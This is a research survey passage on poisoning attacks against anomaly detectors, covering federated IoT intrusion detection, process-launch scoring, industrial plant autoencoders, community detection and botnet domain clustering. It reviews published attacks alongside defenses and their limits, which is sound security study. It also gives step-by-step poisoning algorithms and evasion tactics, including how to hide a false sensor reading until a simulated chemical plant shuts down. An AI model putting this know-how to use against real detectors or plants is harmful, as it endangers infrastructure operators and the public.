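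Earlier attacks on federated learning assumed that the attacker controls some of the sites and can change their models. In the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker controls only devices, such as a hacked weather station. The device mixes a little attack traffic into plenty of normal traffic, and the gateway records both as training data. The researchers added growing amounts of traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, until the existing model raised an alarm. On average, the device could send about 37 attack packets for every 100 normal ones without being detected, a contamination rate of about 27 percent.

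They then simulated 100 gateways using recorded traffic from weather stations. With compromised devices at 20 gateways, each sending 35 attack packets per 100 normal ones, the global model accepted all of the Mirai traffic and all of the normal traffic. Averaging with the 80 clean models did not prevent this because clean gateways have no attack traffic in their data, so their models dilute the poison without specifically correcting it. The attack stopped working reliably only when 5 percent of gateways or fewer were affected.

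One defense groups the submitted models into two clusters and discards the smaller one. With 25 poisoned models out of 100, it removed the poison when there were 30 attack packets per 100 normal ones. At 20 per 100, the poisoned models resembled clean ones, and after three rounds the global model accepted all the attack traffic. Another defense scales down unusually large changes and adds random noise to the average. The attack succeeded against it within four rounds, and the strongest noise made the model reject 5.8 percent of normal traffic.

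Each type of device has its own model, so for an unusual device the attacker needs only a fifth of the few gateways that have one. The attacker can also buy devices and connect them. A fifth of all gateways would be far more, 20,000 homes for a provider with 100,000 customers.

### Flooding the tail of the distribution

Threshold inflation is easiest to see in a detector with no neural network at all. SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and data analytics, studied one that watches which programs start other programs. Word rarely starts the command line, for example, so when it does, an infected document may be responsible. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, describe the detector and three attacks on it. Leaving out some smoothing constants, which Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development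 of Smart Information Systems*, spell out, program *A* starting program *B* gets the score

$$\frac{c_{AB}\; c}{c_A\; c_B}$$

Here *c*_AB is the number of times *A* started *B*, *c*_A is the number of times *A* started anything, *c*_B is the number of times anything started *B*, and *c* is the total number of launches. The score compares *c*_AB with the number expected by chance, and a low score is suspicious. Each computer counts its own launches, and an aggregator adds up the counts.

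The detector then sorts the launches by score and divides them into categories. Category 1 holds the 90 percent with the highest scores, category 2 the next 9 percent, category 3 the next 0.9 percent, and so on. An attacker wants a launch that would reveal the attack to be placed in a low-numbered category. Kirichenko and colleagues numbered the categories 1, 10, 20 and so on. They used counts of about 22.5 million launches on 247 computers over 24 hours, and the attacker controlled one computer.

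The simplest attack reports the telltale launch many times. The attack always worked when the attacker sent 20 percent more reports than the calculated number. If one of the two programs was not very common, a few hundred or a few thousand reports were enough, compared with the roughly 91,000 launches an average computer reports each day.

In a subtler attack, the attacker falsely reports many other unusual launches with even lower scores, but never the telltale launch itself, so that the thresholds drop below the telltale launch's score. This works like the floods in the pool of 1,000 items, except that here a lower threshold is more permissive. In one test, 9,047 false launches moved a pair from category 6 to category 4. They made up 0.04 percent of all launches, so the pair was no longer among the lowest 0.01 percent. In another test, 345,466 false launches, or 1.5 percent of the total,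 moved a pair from category 5 to category 2. That number is almost four times an average computer's daily total, although one computer in the group reported 5.6 million. The first attack could pass for natural change, but the second made low scores about 30 times denser, and an operator who monitored the thresholds would notice.

The third attack reported negative counts, which an aggregator can simply refuse.

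### What stopped the false reports

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes tests of defenses on data from 3,149 computers. Replacing the sum of the reported counts with their median, or discarding the largest half of the counts, stopped one computer from inflating the count of a single pair. Five cooperating computers defeated both methods for four of the five pairs tested, and ten defeated them for all five. The median protects a pair's count only when many honest computers report that pair, and at most five computers reported any of the tested pairs.

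None of these ways of combining reports fully stopped the attack that floods the tail. Most of the rare launches it uses appear only in the attacker's report, so the median is the number the attacker reported. The methods also distorted the model even without an attack. Median counts moved some highly suspicious pairs into category 1, as an attacker would want.

Rejecting whole reports worked better. The project's method, EE-detection, is a one-class detector. It describes each report with 18 numbers, the total and the largest share of launches in each of categories 2 to 10, and fits an elliptic envelope, an ellipsoid around normal reports. It caught all 1,000 poisoned reports in every test with one attacker. More than 99.5 percent of the reports it flagged were poisoned in the tail attack, and about 85 percent in the count attack. AUROR, an older method that splits reports into two clusters,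 missed up to 13 percent of the poisoned reports. When 5 to 50 computers shared the count attack, EE-detection missed one report in one test and none in the others, whereas AUROR missed more than half in two tests and wrongly flagged over 500 honest computers.

The researchers designed the 18 numbers after studying these same attacks, so the results do not show how well the method would work against someone trying to evade it. An attacker with a few dozen computers might keep each report's shares within the usual range, for instance by adding false launches to every category in proportion.

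They also ran EE-detection for three months, without retraining it, on a live stream of over 40,000 reports a day. It rejected between 0.05 and 0.2 percent of them. Of 20 computers it flagged repeatedly, most were servers or machines running unusual but legitimate software, one was malfunctioning, one appeared to be used for malware analysis, and two were undergoing authorized break-in tests. The researchers launched no poisoning attacks during the trial. They had trained the method on a week of about 250,000 unlabeled reports, assuming 0.1 percent were abnormal, so an attacker already active that week could have influenced the filter too.

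## Detectors that watch industrial plants

In an industrial plant, small computers called controllers operate machinery in response to sensor readings. In a water treatment plant, for example, a controller opens valves and starts pumps based on tank levels and flow rates. An attacker who makes a full tank look nearly empty can cause the controller to keep filling it until it overflows. To catch such attacks, researchers have built neural network detectors that learn how a plant's readings normally change together.

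Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai tried to poison these detectors in three papers. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found the detectors hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), most of the attacks they tried succeeded. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated plant that reacts to the false readings. None of the tests involved a working plant.

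### Rebuilding a window of readings

The detector is an autoencoder, which raises an alarm when it reconstructs its input poorly. The input is a window of recent readings, such as the last 20 values of a tank's level, its inflow and the state of its pump. These signals depend on one another, since the level rises when more water flows in than the pump takes out. A false level reading breaks this relation.

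If *x*_{k,j} is the reading of signal *j* at time *k* and *x̂*_{k,j} is its rebuilt value, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\min_{k}\;\max_{j}\;\left|\hat{x}_{k,j}-x_{k,j}\right| > \tau$$

The detector raises an alarm when the largest error among the signals exceeds a threshold τ at every one of the last few moments. If τ is 0.2, largest errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 at three moments in a row raise no alarm, because 0.1 is below 0.2. This keeps brief spikes from causing false alarms.

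Readings drift as equipment ages and raw materials vary. Kravchik and colleagues cite two recordings of the same test plant, made at different times. The recordings differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer one until retrained. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the operator periodically retrains the detector on new readings that raised no alarm.

### An attacker with one false sensor

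In all three papers, the attacker controls a sensor, for example by replacing it, reprogramming it or sending false data over its cable. Sensors are often spread over a large area, while the controller and the network behind it sit in a guarded building. The attacker therefore cannot send different values to the controller and the detector, which earlier researchers had assumed was possible. Backup sensors protect against faults, but an attacker who can reach one sensor can probably reach its neighbors.

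The experiments allow the attacker to falsify only one signal, so the false readings can violate the physical relationships between signals. For example, a falling water level contradicts an inflow sensor that correctly shows water pouring in. The poisoned data must train the network to accept this contradiction in steps small enough to pass the current detector, as in a boiling-frog attack. It must also avoid causing false alarms on normal data, since a burst of them would prompt an investigation.

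Let *D*ₜᵣ be the clean training data, *D*ₚ the poison, *X*ᵃ the planned attack and *w* the network's weights. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{D_p} L(X^a, w^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, w)$$

and to keep the detector's error below τ on both the poison and a set of clean readings. *L* is the error in rebuilding the attack, and ℒ is the error that training minimizes. The attacker knows the network, its settings and the retraining schedule. Kravchik and his co-authors defend this assumption by pointing out that states sponsor many attacks on industrial plants. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule could repeat each dose of poison or leave longer gaps between doses.

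### Two ways to compute the poison

Kravchik and Shabtai introduced both algorithms that the later papers use. The interpolation attack moves from the normal readings toward the planned attack:

1. Take the point halfway between the last accepted poison and the attack.
2. If it raises an alarm, shorten the step and try again.
3. Otherwise add it to the training data, lengthen the step again if it had become shorter, and retrain the detector.
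4. Stop when the attack itself raises no alarm, or when the steps become negligible.

Suppose the true reading is 0, the attacker wants to report 0.8, and the detector raises an alarm when a reported value differs from its rebuilt value by more than 0.2. The detector first rebuilds the reading as 0, so a poison value of 0.4 raises an alarm, but half that value, 0.2, does not. After retraining, the detector might rebuild the reading as 0.15, so the next poison value can be 0.35. Once it rebuilds the reading as 0.6, the attacker can report 0.8 without raising an alarm.

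The back-gradient attack calculates which change to the poison would help most. This is difficult because the poison affects the attack's error only through the weights, which training has changed many times. The algorithm therefore runs the training backward:

1. Retrain the detector with the current poison, and stop if neither the attack nor the clean data raise an alarm.
2. Undo the training steps one at a time. Training subtracted a multiple α of the gradient from the weights, so the algorithm adds it back: *w*ₜ₋₁ = *w*ₜ + α∇ℒ.
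3. At each undone step, add up how a small change to the poison would have altered the weights, and through them the final error on the attack.
4. Change the poison in the direction that reduces this error most.
5. If the changed poison raises an alarm, put the previous version into the training data, reduce the step size by 10 percent and continue from that version.

Both algorithms have to handle overlapping windows. If each window holds 20 readings, one false value appears in up to 20 windows, and the detector has to reconstruct it acceptably in enough of them. Each poisoning sample therefore covers at least one full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying, even if the planned attack is much shorter. If the detector raises alarms on clean data, both algorithms add clean samples until the alarms stop.

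### The 2020 result: hard to poison

Kravchik and Shabtai first tried the attacks on artificial waves, using a detector with windows of two readings. They could teach it to accept a false value at the bottom of a wave, where the value lay within the normal range. At the top, where the false value exceeded anything in the training data, neither algorithm could hide a significant attack. The amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the training data.

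The researchers then used recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working copy of a water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover 51 signals, sampled every second, over seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks. Ten of the attacks suited the experiment. Most pushed a sensor far outside its normal range, for example to 1.8 on a scale where the highest training value was 1, so the researchers reduced the size of the attacks until poisoning seemed feasible.

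Even then, Kravchik and Shabtai could hide only four of the ten attacks. One of the four needed no poison because the detector's error on it was already below the threshold. Adding two more signals to the detector blocked the other three, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 exposed the one that had needed no poison. They concluded that such detectors are more robust than neural networks that classify images or malware. They suggested that this is because physical laws give the data a strong internal structure, and because their small network had few weights that could be adjusted without spoiling its results on normal data.

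### The reversal

A year later, Kravchik and colleagues reported success with all seven SWaT attacks they kept, each of which falsifies a water level. The table gives the number of poisoning samples each algorithm needed for windows of 2, 10, 20 and 30 readings. A dash means the algorithm found no solution within 300 rounds.

| SWaT attack | False report | Threshold | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
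|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Level rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 | 1 / 1 / 11 / 9 |
| 7 | Level jumps dangerously high | 0.2 | 1 / 1 / 6 / 15 | 1 / 9 / 21 / 11 |
| 16 | Level falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 / – / – / – | 1 / – / – / – |
| 31 | Level jumps low | 0.1 | 11 / 31 / 29 / 39 | – / – / – / – |
| 32 | Level jumps dangerously high | 0.2 | 1 / 3 / 5 / 5 | 1 / 2 / 5 / 10 |
| 33 | Level jumps high | 0.2 | 2 / 3 / 11 / 19 | 1 / 6 / 9 / – |
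| 36 | Level jumps dangerously low | 0.2 | 1 / 2 / 35 / 32 | 1 / 4 / 8 / 9 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the back-gradient attack in 20. At the threshold of 0.2, one or two samples were enough to hide the slow attacks, 3 and 16, regardless of window length.

The algorithms were essentially the same as in 2020, so the reversal must come mainly from differences in the experiment. Attack 33 is the clearest evidence. In 2020, a detector that monitored four signals resisted this attack even after the researchers had reduced its size to a quarter of the normal range. In 2021, a detector for the same four signals accepted a change as large as the whole range after one or two poisoning samples.

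The later papers do not discuss the earlier result, but two changes probably explain much of the difference. The 2020 tests used the recorded attack data, in which the other sensors also reflect the plant's reaction and any drift since the training period. In 2021 the researchers applied the same falsifications to a stretch of normal training data, because they did not know the true readings during the attacks. The poisoning then had to make the detector accept one false signal among ordinary ones. The researchers also dropped three of the 2020 attacks, including two that had pushed a flow sensor more than 20 times beyond its normal range.

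The 2021 version is closer to the start of an attack, before the plant has reacted, while the 2020 version covers more of what the detector would see later. Together, the results suggest that an attacker can hide a false reading fairly easily but has much more trouble hiding its consequences.

### How much poison, and against which model

On artificial waves in the 2021 paper, the back-gradient attack usually did better than interpolation. With windows of 12 readings and a normal range 1 wide, it used 26 poisoned samples to hide a false value 0.9 away from the true one. Interpolation reached only 0.5 and needed 106 samples. The original training data had only 10 samples, so the poisoned samples outnumbered the clean ones in both cases. If one cycle lasted an hour, 106 samples of two cycles each would take almost nine days, during which natural drift or an attentive operator could spoil the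 attack.

On most of the plant data, interpolation did at least as well as the method that takes small, calculated steps. Kravchik and colleagues think its large steps suit loosely related real sensors, while small steps suit artificial signals that depend exactly on one another. With either method, one round of computing the poison took 28 to 84 seconds, so 300 rounds could take up to seven hours.

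Kravchik and colleagues repeated the tests in 2022 on two more data sets. BATADAL comes from a simulation of a town's water distribution network, and WADI comes from a small physical copy of one. Interpolation hid the BATADAL attack with at most 8 samples and the WADI attack with at most 3, but it failed on WADI with windows of 30. The back-gradient attack failed on BATADAL with windows of 30 and needed between 18 and 135 samples on WADI.

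They also tested attackers who were wrong about the detector, using artificial waves:

- **Training method.** The attacker assumed ordinary gradient descent, but the detector used one of two variants, Momentum or Adam. The paper reports that 40 percent of the successful poisons still worked with Momentum and 28 percent with Adam, out of 32 successes. However, its table of outcomes contains only 16 successes, of which 13 carried over to Momentum and 9 to Adam. The true rates therefore seem to be 81 and 56 percent.
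- **Window length.** Poison designed for short windows usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but rarely the other way around. The researchers added all the poison at once, without checking whether the detector would have flagged it.
- **Type of network.** Poison designed for the autoencoder failed against a convolutional network, which scans the readings with small filters, in all 70 tests. It did reduce that network's error on the attack by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack.

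An attacker who doesn't know the network's type may thus fail completely.

### A plant that reacts

In a real plant, the controller acts on every poisoned reading, whereas a recording doesn't change in response to the attack. Kravchik and colleagues therefore attacked the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable settings. The plant shuts itself down if a pressure, temperature or liquid level becomes unsafe. The attacker wants to cause a shutdown somewhere other than at the false sensor, and only after the tampering has ended.

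One of the four attacks adds 7 units to the reported flow out of a tank called the separator for almost three hours. The controller reacts to the apparent increase by closing the valve, so liquid builds up in the separator. When the sensor reports the true flow again, it looks far too low, and the controller opens the valve wide. The liquid rushes into the next tank, the stripper, and overfills it, so the plant shuts down.

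The simulated controllers respond to the poison by changing several other signals, and the detector raises an alarm if those changes do not fit its model of normal behavior. The poison also makes the plant less stable. In one test, an attack caused more shutdowns after four doses of poison than it did on an undisturbed plant, even at lower strengths. An attacker could therefore shut the plant down by accident before the detector was poisoned enough to miss the planned attack.

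To solve these problems, the researchers trained two extra models on simulated attacks. A neural network predicted how the other signals would respond, so the interpolation attack could include their response when it tested a poison. A random forest of 100 decision trees estimated the probability of a shutdown. The attacker injected poison only when this probability was below 0.4 and launched the attack only when it was above 0.8, so the attacker might have to wait a long time.

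| Attack on the simulated plant | Poisoning samples | Alarms without poison | Alarms with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of one ingredient reads too high | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Separator outflow reads too high | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| Separator outflow reads too low | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Separator outflow stuck at one value | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The detector used windows of 20 readings. All 71 remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to help the operator. The researchers left out the back-gradient attack because it was too erratic for the simulated plant.

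These four successes show that poisoning can work when the plant reacts to the attack, but the attacker could practice on an exact copy of the target. The shutdown model for one attack used more than 19,000 simulated cases, and nobody can run that many trials on a real plant without attracting attention. An attacker with an imperfect simulator would predict the plant's reactions less accurately, but the researchers did not measure how much that would affect the attack.

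### Which mitigations worked

Lowering the detection threshold was the most effective defense in the tests. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, poisoning could not hide the slow attack 16 when windows were 10 or longer. For attack 7, each window length had a threshold below which no poisoning succeeded. On the SWaT data, the threshold could drop to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but a plant that drifts more between retrainings might have false alarms at such a low setting.

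Longer windows usually force the attacker to send more poison, and they reduce accuracy only slightly. The detector's average F1 score over all SWaT attacks fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with windows of 40. But longer windows didn't help on recorded signals from the Tennessee Eastman simulation, where one poisoned sample was almost always enough for the attack to succeed against windows of 12 and 22, while windows of 2 sometimes took dozens.

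The researchers also ran two detectors together, one with windows of 2 and one with windows of 22, and raised an alarm if either did. To hide a false value 0.5 away from the true one, the interpolation attack needed 8 samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against both. The combination did not stop the attack, and the researchers tested it only on artificial waves.

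Finally, the network's last layer can limit its output. In the 2021 and 2022 tests, normal readings lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the last layer could not produce values outside −1 to 1. The detector could therefore never learn to reconstruct a reading far above the normal range, however long the poisoning lasted.

### Attacks already in the archive

All of these experiments start from a detector trained on clean data, but operators often build detectors from archives that may already contain attacks. An export might lose its labels, or someone might record the wrong start time for an incident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026, tested 11 detectors on SWaT data contaminated in three ways:

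- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack readings to the normal training data.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- **Feature noise** leaves the number of readings unchanged but adds random noise to some normal ones, with a spread of 15 percent of each signal's own spread.

The amounts were 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the clean training data. The table gives each detector's F1 score, averaged over three runs, after clean training and in the worst of the 12 contaminated conditions.

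| Detector | What marks an anomaly | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Large error in rebuilding a window of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Lower density than around its neighbors | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Little variation in the angles to its neighbors | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Large error in rebuilding one reading of all signals | 0.87 | 0.57 |
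| Nearest neighbors | Large distance to the fifth-closest training item | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Large residual | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | Rare values of individual signals | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the large clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Few random cuts needed to separate it | 0.73 | 0.73 |
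| Robust covariance | Distance from a center computed without outliers | 0.73 | 0.60 |

A detector that raised an alarm on every reading would score about 0.22, because 12 percent of the test readings are attacks. Three of the five best detectors fell to that score or slightly below. Random injection of 1 percent cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbor detector's from 0.85 to 0.34.

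The nearest-neighbor detector is easy to mislead because just five training items close to an attack can make that attack look normal. The 1 percent is about 2,800 attack readings, or nearly 80 for each of the 36 attacks if they are evenly spread. PCA, histograms and isolation forests summarize all the data, so a few readings affect them less. Targeted injection did less damage at first, probably because readings near the average represent only some kinds of attack, but at 10 percent it also badly hurt the detectors that rely on neighbors. Feature noise had little effect, which is unsurprising because it was so faint.

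PCA was stable in the plant study but not in the attacks on the backbone detector, where the attackers designed their chaff to change the variance along a chosen flow. The plant study added recorded attacks without regard to how PCA works. Its results are therefore evidence that PCA tolerates attacks left in the training data through careless record keeping, but not that it withstands an attacker who knows which detector the operator runs.

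The experiment may exaggerate the damage to some detectors. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the study split the readings at random, so a reading in the contaminated training data could come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps one second earlier. A new attack would resemble the contamination less. For the LSTM autoencoder, the study drew the contamination from the same random pool but took the test data from the second half of the attack recording, so the model was probably trained on some of the readings it later had to detect.

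In another respect the test is too lenient, because the study set the thresholds using labeled data. As in the tests of six deep detectors on network data, contamination therefore could not inflate them. The study also used only one plant.

### Slow poison and a dirty start

The online attacks and the contaminated archive differ most in how bad readings get into the training data. An online attacker has to get each addition past the current detector, so each must be mild, and the poisoned data can end up outnumbering the clean data. Nothing filters an archive before the first training, so it can contain the complete attack, and contamination of 1 percent can be enough. Contaminating an archive also takes no skilled attacker, since an attack left unlabeled does the same damage.

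A skilled online attacker can choose which attack to hide and keep the detector accurate on everything else. Contamination with random attack readings, by contrast, lowers detection of many attacks at once, so an operator who tests the detector on known attacks is more likely to notice. Someone who wanted to hide one attack by tampering with the archived data would mislabel only the readings from that attack.

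Defenses against one kind of poisoning do not work well against the other. Two autoencoders with different windows make slow poisoning harder, but if both are trained on the same mislabeled attack, both may accept it. Lowering the threshold helps only if the network still reconstructs the attack poorly. Nobody has tested both kinds of poisoning on the same detector, although a plant could face them together. An attack archived as normal data also weakens the alarm that an online attacker has to avoid, and if the detector already accepts the attack, slow poisoning is unnecessary.

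## Attacks on community detection and graph embeddings

Some unsupervised learners work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a social network, for example, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. An attacker can poison a graph by adding or removing edges, and on many networks anyone with an account can do that. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, give the example of spammers who create fake followers.

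### Communities and modularity

A community is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. Community detection divides a graph into such groups without labels. Many algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, a score that Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed for choosing the number of communities. Modularity compares the share of edges inside communities with the share expected if the same nodes, each with the same number of edges, were connected at random:

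$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The graph has *m* edges, of which *L*_c lie inside community *c*. A node's degree is its number of edges, and *d*_c is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in community *c*.

Suppose A, B and C form one triangle, D, E and F form another, and an edge from C to D joins them. The graph has 7 edges. Each triangle contains 3 of them, and the degrees of its nodes sum to 7, so splitting the graph into the two triangles gives a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357. Putting all six nodes in a single community gives 0.

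Now C drops its edge to B and connects to E. The first group keeps 2 internal edges and has a total degree of 6, while the second has 3 internal edges and a total degree of 8. The same split now scores 5/7 − (6/14)² − (8/14)² = 0.204. It is still the best split, but moving C into the second group scores almost as high, at 0.194. If C also connects to F, the original split scores 0.117 and moving C scores 0.180. Changing three edges is thus enough to make the algorithm put C with D, E and F and leave A and B on their own.

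Trying every possible split takes far too long on a large graph. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* rewrites modularity in terms of the eigenvectors of a matrix, which gives a much faster search. The Louvain algorithm, another fast method, starts with every node in its own community and merges communities as long as modularity rises.

### Cutting friends inside, adding friends outside

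In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) studied whether a group could hide from community detection algorithms by changing its own connections. They had in mind both activists under oppressive governments and terrorists sought by security agencies. In their method, DICE (Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally), a group with a budget of *b* changes removes *d* edges between its members and adds *b* − *d* edges from members to outsiders. The members don't need to know the whole network or which algorithm is being used.

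To measure the result, Waniek and colleagues combined two quantities. One is high when the members are spread evenly over many of the communities that the algorithm returns. The other is the share of outsiders who end up in a community with a member:

$$\mu = \alpha\,\frac{k-1}{\max(K-1,\,1)\; s} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{h}{\max(n-g,\,1)}$$

The algorithm returns *K* communities, of which *k* contain members of the hidden group, and *s* is the largest number of group members in any one community. The graph has *n* nodes, the group has *g* members, and *h* outsiders share a community with at least one group member. The weight α was 0.5 in the experiments. The paper's formula adds up the outsiders in all communities, which would always make the second fraction 1, so *h* here follows the paper's description in words.

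The measure runs from 0, when the algorithm finds the group exactly, to 1. After C's three changes, the first fraction is 1/2 and the second is 3/3, so the triangle of A, B and C scores 0.75. But A and B still form a community by themselves, so a high score does not mean that every member is hidden.

Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms on the networks behind the September 11, Bali and Madrid attacks, on fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on randomly generated graphs. Each test began with a community that the algorithm had found exactly, and the group made about as many changes as it had members, choosing the edges at random. DICE hid the group better from some algorithms than from others, and it seemed least effective against Infomap. The balance between cutting and adding edges mattered little, so a group that wants to keep its real friendships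 can mostly add edges, although each new friend has to accept the request.

"Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network" (Waniek et al., 2018) studies how a person can look less important in a network without losing influence. Finding the best changes is NP-complete for most measures of importance, so no known method does it quickly on large networks. A simple rule still worked well, in which the person introduces their best-connected friend to some of their other friends and then drops the link to that friend. A few such changes disguised Mohamed Atta's leading position in the September 11 terrorist network.

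### Hiding a botnet's domain names

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that take orders from one operator. Some malware generates hundreds of domain names a day and tries each of them, but the operator registers only a few, so the other lookups fail. Pleiades, a detector in commercial use, builds a graph that links each computer to the nonexistent names it looked up. Computers with the same malware look up the same names, so those names form a cluster. A classifier then assigns each cluster to a malware family based on the characters in its names.

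Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, built their own version of Pleiades and attacked it. They used 12 days of traffic from an American telecommunications company, averaging 262,000 computers and 1.8 million nonexistent names a day. Their attacks fit the definition of poisoning because the clustering learns from the same queries it groups, and the malware sends some of those queries. They do not use the term because they assume that the defender chose the settings and trained the classifier on clean data.

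In targeted noise injection, the malware looks up a decoy name from the same computers each time it looks up a name it generated. The real name and its decoy then have the same edges, so no method that uses only the graph can separate them. At least half of the cluster is noise, which makes it harder to classify correctly. The attack resembles the decoy flows that Perdisci, also a co-author of this paper, used against Polygraph in 2006.

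Chen and colleagues compared three attackers who differ in what they know about the graph. All three know the algorithms, their settings and the features, and can test names on a similar classifier, so even "minimal" knowledge is considerable. The table gives the results for one decoy per name against spectral clustering, which groups nodes using the main patterns of a matrix and was the method in the original Pleiades.

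| Knowledge | Source of the decoy names | Probability that the classifier gave the true family |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: the attacker's own infected computers | Invented from common words and popular site names | 0% for 84% of clusters |
| Moderate: also the traffic of a university with 8,782 computers | Rare names from that university | Under 20% for 98.3% of clusters |
| Perfect: also the defender's data | Rare names from the defender's own graph | At most 10% for 86% of clusters |

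Before the attack, the classifier mislabeled 1 of 267 clusters. Afterward it mislabeled all of them at every level of attacker knowledge, so an attacker gains little by stealing the defender's data. The minimal attack also worked against the other two methods that Chen and colleagues tried. The share of correct labels fell from 80 to 2 percent with Louvain and from 89 to 0.8 percent with node2vec, a relative of DeepWalk (explained in the next part).

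The decoys make infected computers send more failed lookups, which could make them stand out. About 91 percent of them already looked up more nonexistent names than 95 percent of all computers, and adding one decoy per name raised their average percentile rank by only 0.11 points. The other 9 percent rose from the 70th to the 89th percentile on average. A defender who investigated every computer above the 95th percentile would have to check about 13,000 each day.

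The small community attack reduces the number of lookups. Spectral clustering kept only the 35 strongest patterns in the graph, and small, thinly connected groups tend to be merged into one huge mixed cluster, which researchers call the "death star". The attacker therefore has the malware use fewer names, or has fewer computers look up each name. Chen and colleagues tested every combination of these two numbers on a group of 618 names and 10 infected computers.

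About 75 percent of the combinations worked, so an attacker with minimal knowledge would probably succeed by picking one at random, but could not check the result. An attacker with the defender's data could find the option that sacrificed the least, which was to keep 380 names and let all 10 computers query them. The infected computers would then share more connections than before the attack, when many possible pairs of computer and name were unused. An attacker with the university data could test combinations on that smaller graph. Every combination that worked there also worked on the larger graph, where small groups are harder to detect, but the attacker would give up more names than necessary.

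The other methods made this attack harder. Louvain treats a small separate group as its own community, so the attacker would need nearly one name generator per infected computer. With node2vec, 71 percent of the combinations worked, but success was certain only if the malware used at most 40 names or a single computer queried each name.

Chen and colleagues propose that defenders choose settings by attacking their own system. Keeping 200 patterns instead of 35 reduced the success rate of the small community attack to about 25 percent. To be sure of hiding, the attacker would then have to cut the list to about 60 names, losing 79 percent of the original connections. To counter noise injection, the researchers retrained the classifier on clusters that contained decoys, which raised the share of correct labels to 98 percent with both Louvain and node2vec. The false positive rate rose for most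 families, in one case from 0.32 to as much as 1.64 percent. Retraining prepares the classifier only for the kind of noise in its training data, and the clusters remain mixed. The traffic contained some real attempts to evade detection, all of which failed.

### From random walks to a matrix

A graph embedding is a list of numbers for each node, learned so that nodes in similar positions get similar numbers. Programs can then use the lists to classify nodes or predict missing edges. *DeepWalk* (2014) builds the lists from random walks on the graph, treating each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. A walk starts at a node and repeatedly steps to a random neighbor, which might give the sequence B, A, C, D, F in the example of the two triangles. An algorithm designed for words then adjusts the lists so that nodes that often occur near each other on walks get similar numbers.

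An attacker who wants to damage the embedding has to predict the effect of adding or removing an edge. This is hard because one edge changes the set of possible walks, and the embedding depends on the walks through a long training process. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017) offers a way around the walks by proving that DeepWalk and several similar methods in effect factorize a matrix. Let *A* be the table of edges, with a 1 wherever two nodes are connected, and let *D* hold the degrees on its diagonal. The matrix is

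$$M = \frac{\text{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^{\,r}\right) D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A$$

An entry of *P*ʳ is the probability that a walk from one node is at another after *r* steps. *T* is the largest number of steps at which DeepWalk counts two nodes as near each other, vol(*A*) is the sum of all degrees, and *b* is a training setting. DeepWalk effectively raises all entries below 1 to 1, takes logarithms, and approximates the result with *K* patterns. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give the strength of each pattern, in decreasing order, so the error of the best approximation is

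$$\mathcal{L} = \sqrt{\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2}$$

An attacker can therefore measure the damage to the embedding from the strength of the patterns it leaves out, without simulating a single walk.

### Estimating the effect of one edge

Computing the singular values again for every possible change would still take too long. Cora, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, has almost four million pairs of nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann found a shortcut. They solve *A***u** = λ*D***u** once for the original graph, which gives a set of eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors **u**. If an edge between nodes *i* and *j* changes, each eigenvalue changes by approximately

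$$\Delta\lambda = \Delta w\,\big(2u_i u_j - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big)$$

where Δ*w* is 1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one. The attacker needs only two entries of each eigenvector, so testing a change takes very little computation.

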